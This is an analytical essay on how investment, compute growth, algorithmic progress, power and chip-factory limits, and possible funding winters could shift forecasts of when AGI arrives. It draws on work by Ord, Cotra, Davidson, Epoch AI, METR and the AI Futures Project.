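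Most forecasts that include money describe a loop. A developer buys computing power and hires researchers, who build a more capable model. Customers pay more for that model than for the last one, and the developer spends the revenue on building the next. Investors can speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. OpenAI has described its own business this way, in a passage that ends "The cycle compounds". A reader quoted the passage to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion from February 2026.

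The loop can break at any step. If chip factories and power stations are already at full capacity, more spending raises prices instead of adding computers. Extra computing power may improve a model too little for customers to care. Competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers, or investors may lose patience, as some did in October 2026.

Ord's reader also suggested that employers might value work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long would be worth only twice as much. If each such model cost more than twice as much to build as the last, costs would eventually exceed revenue. For example, if the first generation costs $4 billion and earns $20 billion, and each later generation costs five times as much as the last and earns twice as much, the second generation earns $40 billion on a cost of $20 billion, but the third earns $80 billion on a cost of $100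 billion. The reader thought this too simple because, for example, an agent that finishes a whole job also saves its employer the trouble of supervising each part.

### A hundredfold increase in computing power

Suppose, as an illustration, that the computing power used to train the largest model grows 5 times a year, and that chips give 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year. Spending has to supply the rest, so it grows by 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. If computing power grows g times a year, a hundredfold increase takes

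ln 100 / ln g

years. With g at 5, this is 2.9 years, and a training run that cost $1 billion at the start costs $38 billion at the end. If spending stops growing, only the chips improve, g falls to 1.4, and the same increase takes 13.7 years.

Both growth rates in the example are plausible. Training compute for the leading models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The example uses 5, the top of that range. At a factor of 4, the hundredfold increase would take 3.3 years. The hardware growth rate of 1.4 comes from *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum reply to Ord's essays.

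The example leaves out longer training runs. A company that owns its chips can get more computing from them by running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that runs used to lengthen by 26% to 50% a year, and predicts 10% to 20% a year until 2030. If runs lengthened by 30% a year, chip purchases would have to grow only 2.7 times a year instead of 3.6. But a 100-day run would then last more than a year within five years, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs that long unlikely. Once runs could no longer lengthen, developers would have to buy more chips to keep up the same growth in computing.

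Better algorithms make a larger difference. The reply to Ord estimates that they roughly triple effective compute, the algorithm-adjusted measure in *GATE*, each year. If this continued regardless of spending, a spending freeze would cause only a short delay. However, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithms improve more slowly when computing power grows more slowly. The table applies both views to the example.

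| What has to grow a hundredfold | Years if spending keeps growing | Years if spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power alone | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| Effective compute, with algorithms improving threefold a year regardless | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Effective compute, with algorithms slowing in step with computing power | 1.7 | 8.1 |

A freeze in spending would therefore delay AGI by about a year and a half on one view of algorithms and by more than six years on the other, so two forecasters who agree about investors could still disagree by five years about the length of the delay.

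### Cotra's spending assumption

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made willingness to pay an explicit part of a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that training, given falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. The median estimate was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

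Cotra's main assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. She also expected computing per dollar to double every two and a half years. Together, these assumptions imply that training compute multiplies by about 1.9 each year after 2025, so a hundredfold increase takes 7.4 years.

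Spending seems to have grown faster than Cotra assumed. Her assumption implies that the largest training run in 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude, so a single run that used a quarter of this would have cost more. Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so an exact comparison is impossible.

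The 1% ceiling, which is about $300 billion for the United States today, still matters. Starting from $1 billion, spending would reach it around 2041 if it doubled every two years, but in 2029 if it grew 3.6-fold each year. Strong incentives can therefore bring AGI forward by compressing sixteen years of Cotra's projected spending growth into a few. If AGI has not arrived when spending reaches the ceiling, progress would have to rely much more on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

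In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that useful AI could raise spending and speed up research before then, an effect that a fixed schedule of budgets leaves out.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson built this feedback into a model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In the model, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows. Investors respond by putting more of the economy's output into chips and training, and AI takes over part of the research on both chips and software. Davidson's central estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

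In such a model, the incentive gets much stronger as AGI comes closer, because each improvement pays for part of the next. Weak demand in an earlier decade is therefore poor evidence of how much developers will spend shortly before AGI. One critic objected that a boom also attracts investors who cannot tell good research from bad, so each extra dollar buys less progress. That is probably true, but the same happens with fashionable technologies in other industries, and only a great deal of waste would cancel out a tenfold increase in spending.

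### Revenue as a measure of capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue differently. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) predicts when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The method starts from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first reached the Automated Coder level. If their guess were $1 trillion a year (an invented figure), a leader now earning $70 billion a year would get there in about 18 months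 with revenue growing sixfold each year, or in almost four years with revenue only doubling each year.

Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, with a middle estimate of five to seven times a year. In the following quarter, revenue grew by 47%, an annual pace of 4.7 times. This is slightly below their range, but a single quarter is weak evidence. Anthropic also said that it could not supply all the computing power its customers wanted, and such a shortage can limit revenue even if the models are improving as fast as before.

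The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The project therefore gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The revenue method uses sales mainly as a measure of how capable AI has become, and its forecast does not depend on each company reinvesting them. Competition could eventually leave a company earning very little from AGI, even if its revenue had been a good guide to when AGI would arrive.

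### Slower growth from 2027

Ord expects the returns from scaling to shrink. In the February discussion, he predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his argument concerns reinforcement learning, which developers had been expanding quickly from a small base. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pre-training a model and $10 million on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from $110 million to $200 million, which is less than double. Getting the same gain again requires another tenfold increase, which raises the total to $1.1 billion, five and a half times as much.

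Ord added that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Benchmarks test many of the same skills, so their scores may exaggerate progress in other kinds of work. If so, investors who judge models by benchmarks may keep funding them for a while after they stop becoming much more useful to most employers.

Whitfill and colleagues study what happens if the computing power itself grows more slowly. They use METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, and derive that

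growth in task length = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing power

Here, s measures how strongly task length responds to effective compute, λ measures how much experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Task length and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that the multiplier stayed constant. If it still does, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of task length, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

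The researchers checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the relationship between computing power and task length well, although the largest models fell slightly below the line. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Easier milestones are delayed less because AI reaches them before the slowdown begins. AGI would presumably need to do long tasks reliably, so its date depends especially on whether investment keeps growing through the end of the decade.

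### Power stations and chip factories

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether developers could keep scaling if they had the money. It estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2022 would reach that size in 2028 or 2029. Electricity was likely to become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI's work on moving data between chips found that this could also cause serious difficulties, starting at 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

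Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Companies have already announced projects that cost more than $200 billion, but nobody can build nine reactors in three years at an ordinary price. A developer could use gas turbines or spread the training over several sites, but either option would cost more and still take time.

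Even a very large budget may therefore save only a few years. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a three-year American project that spends $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. The project could pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Its total budget of $732 billion is about what the four largest technology companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, so a government would now have to compete with them for chips.

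### The record of funding collapses

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in computing, investment and energy will probably continue to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons why that growth might not continue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd accepts that revenue seems to be accelerating, but suggests that Claude Mythos may owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

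People who expect an outright fall in funding can point to two earlier "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Britain cut most of its support, and American funding shrank in the same decade. The second winter came in the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and DARPA cut back the AI research in its Strategic Computing program.

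Funding for AI has collapsed twice in the 70 years since researchers founded the field, which suggests about a 25% chance of another collapse in any given decade. But two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and AI brought in far less money from customers in both periods than it does now. Many companies bought expert systems in the 1980s, but that market was tiny compared with the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic alone earned in the first nine months of 2026. If investors left, Anthropic could use that revenue to keep training models, but it could not increase its spending several-fold each year. The most likely modern winter would therefore look more like the frozen spending in the example than like the collapse of the 1970s. Large borrowing makes a sharper fall possible, since a company that can't pay for its contracts may have to give up computing power it already uses.

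The length of an AI winter matters more than how far spending falls. Suppose spending halves, stays there for three years, and then grows 3.6 times a year again. Because chips would keep improving, computing power would be about 1.4 times its original level after the three years. The hundredfold increase would then take 5.7 years instead of 2.9, a delay almost as long as the winter. If there is a 25% chance of such a winter before AGI, the average forecast becomes about eight months later. Turning a short timeline into a long one would take a much longer winter, or a much higher chance of one.

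### When money is not what is missing

Suppose AGI needs a hundredfold increase in computing power and one discovery that will take ten years. Doubling the budget for chips would not bring AGI closer. Spending some of the money on more researchers could speed up the discovery, but only if they knew roughly where to look, as Levin and Maas argued in their account of crash programmes.

Ege Erdil's forecasts show that someone can come to expect much more revenue from AI without expecting AGI much sooner. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil, then a researcher there, said he had been too pessimistic about revenue. In late 2023 he had thought that AI laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. By 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly earning at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year. Yet he had shortened his forecast for AI that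 could do any remote job only from about 40 years to 30. He thought that AI was still poor at carrying out plans and adapting when they went wrong, and that these abilities had improved much more slowly than mathematics. His colleague Matthew Barnett, who saw much the same revenue, expected AI to have the abilities needed to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years. Coding agents have since become much better at long tasks, which is evidence against Erdil's view of how fast these abilities improve, at least in software.

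AI could also speed up progress without a matching rise in spending. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examined how much Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

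The result conflicts with Ord's expectation of a slight slowdown in 2026, but not yet with his prediction for 2027. It also casts doubt on the assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that research depends on computing power and not on labour. They exclude what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI so quickly that progress no longer depends on getting more chips. If one began, a developer would need much less revenue from each model to build the next.

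Anthropic has probably not reached that point. Employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress had only doubled. They may have exaggerated, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, may have slowed overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier forum post, estimated a similar gap, with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 15% to 20% faster. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with more money can run more of them. They make research cheaper, but they also give developers another reason to spend.

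METR's report changed several forecasts within days, although nobody's reasons for wanting AGI had changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

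Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The AI Futures Project had decided in August to forecast how soon AI could arrive if progress went as fast as technically feasible, without estimating how likely a slowdown was. More evidence that companies want AGI cannot bring such a forecast forward, because it already assumes that they will build AGI as fast as they can. Predicting the actual date requires adding the delays that laws, pauses and lost funding would cause.
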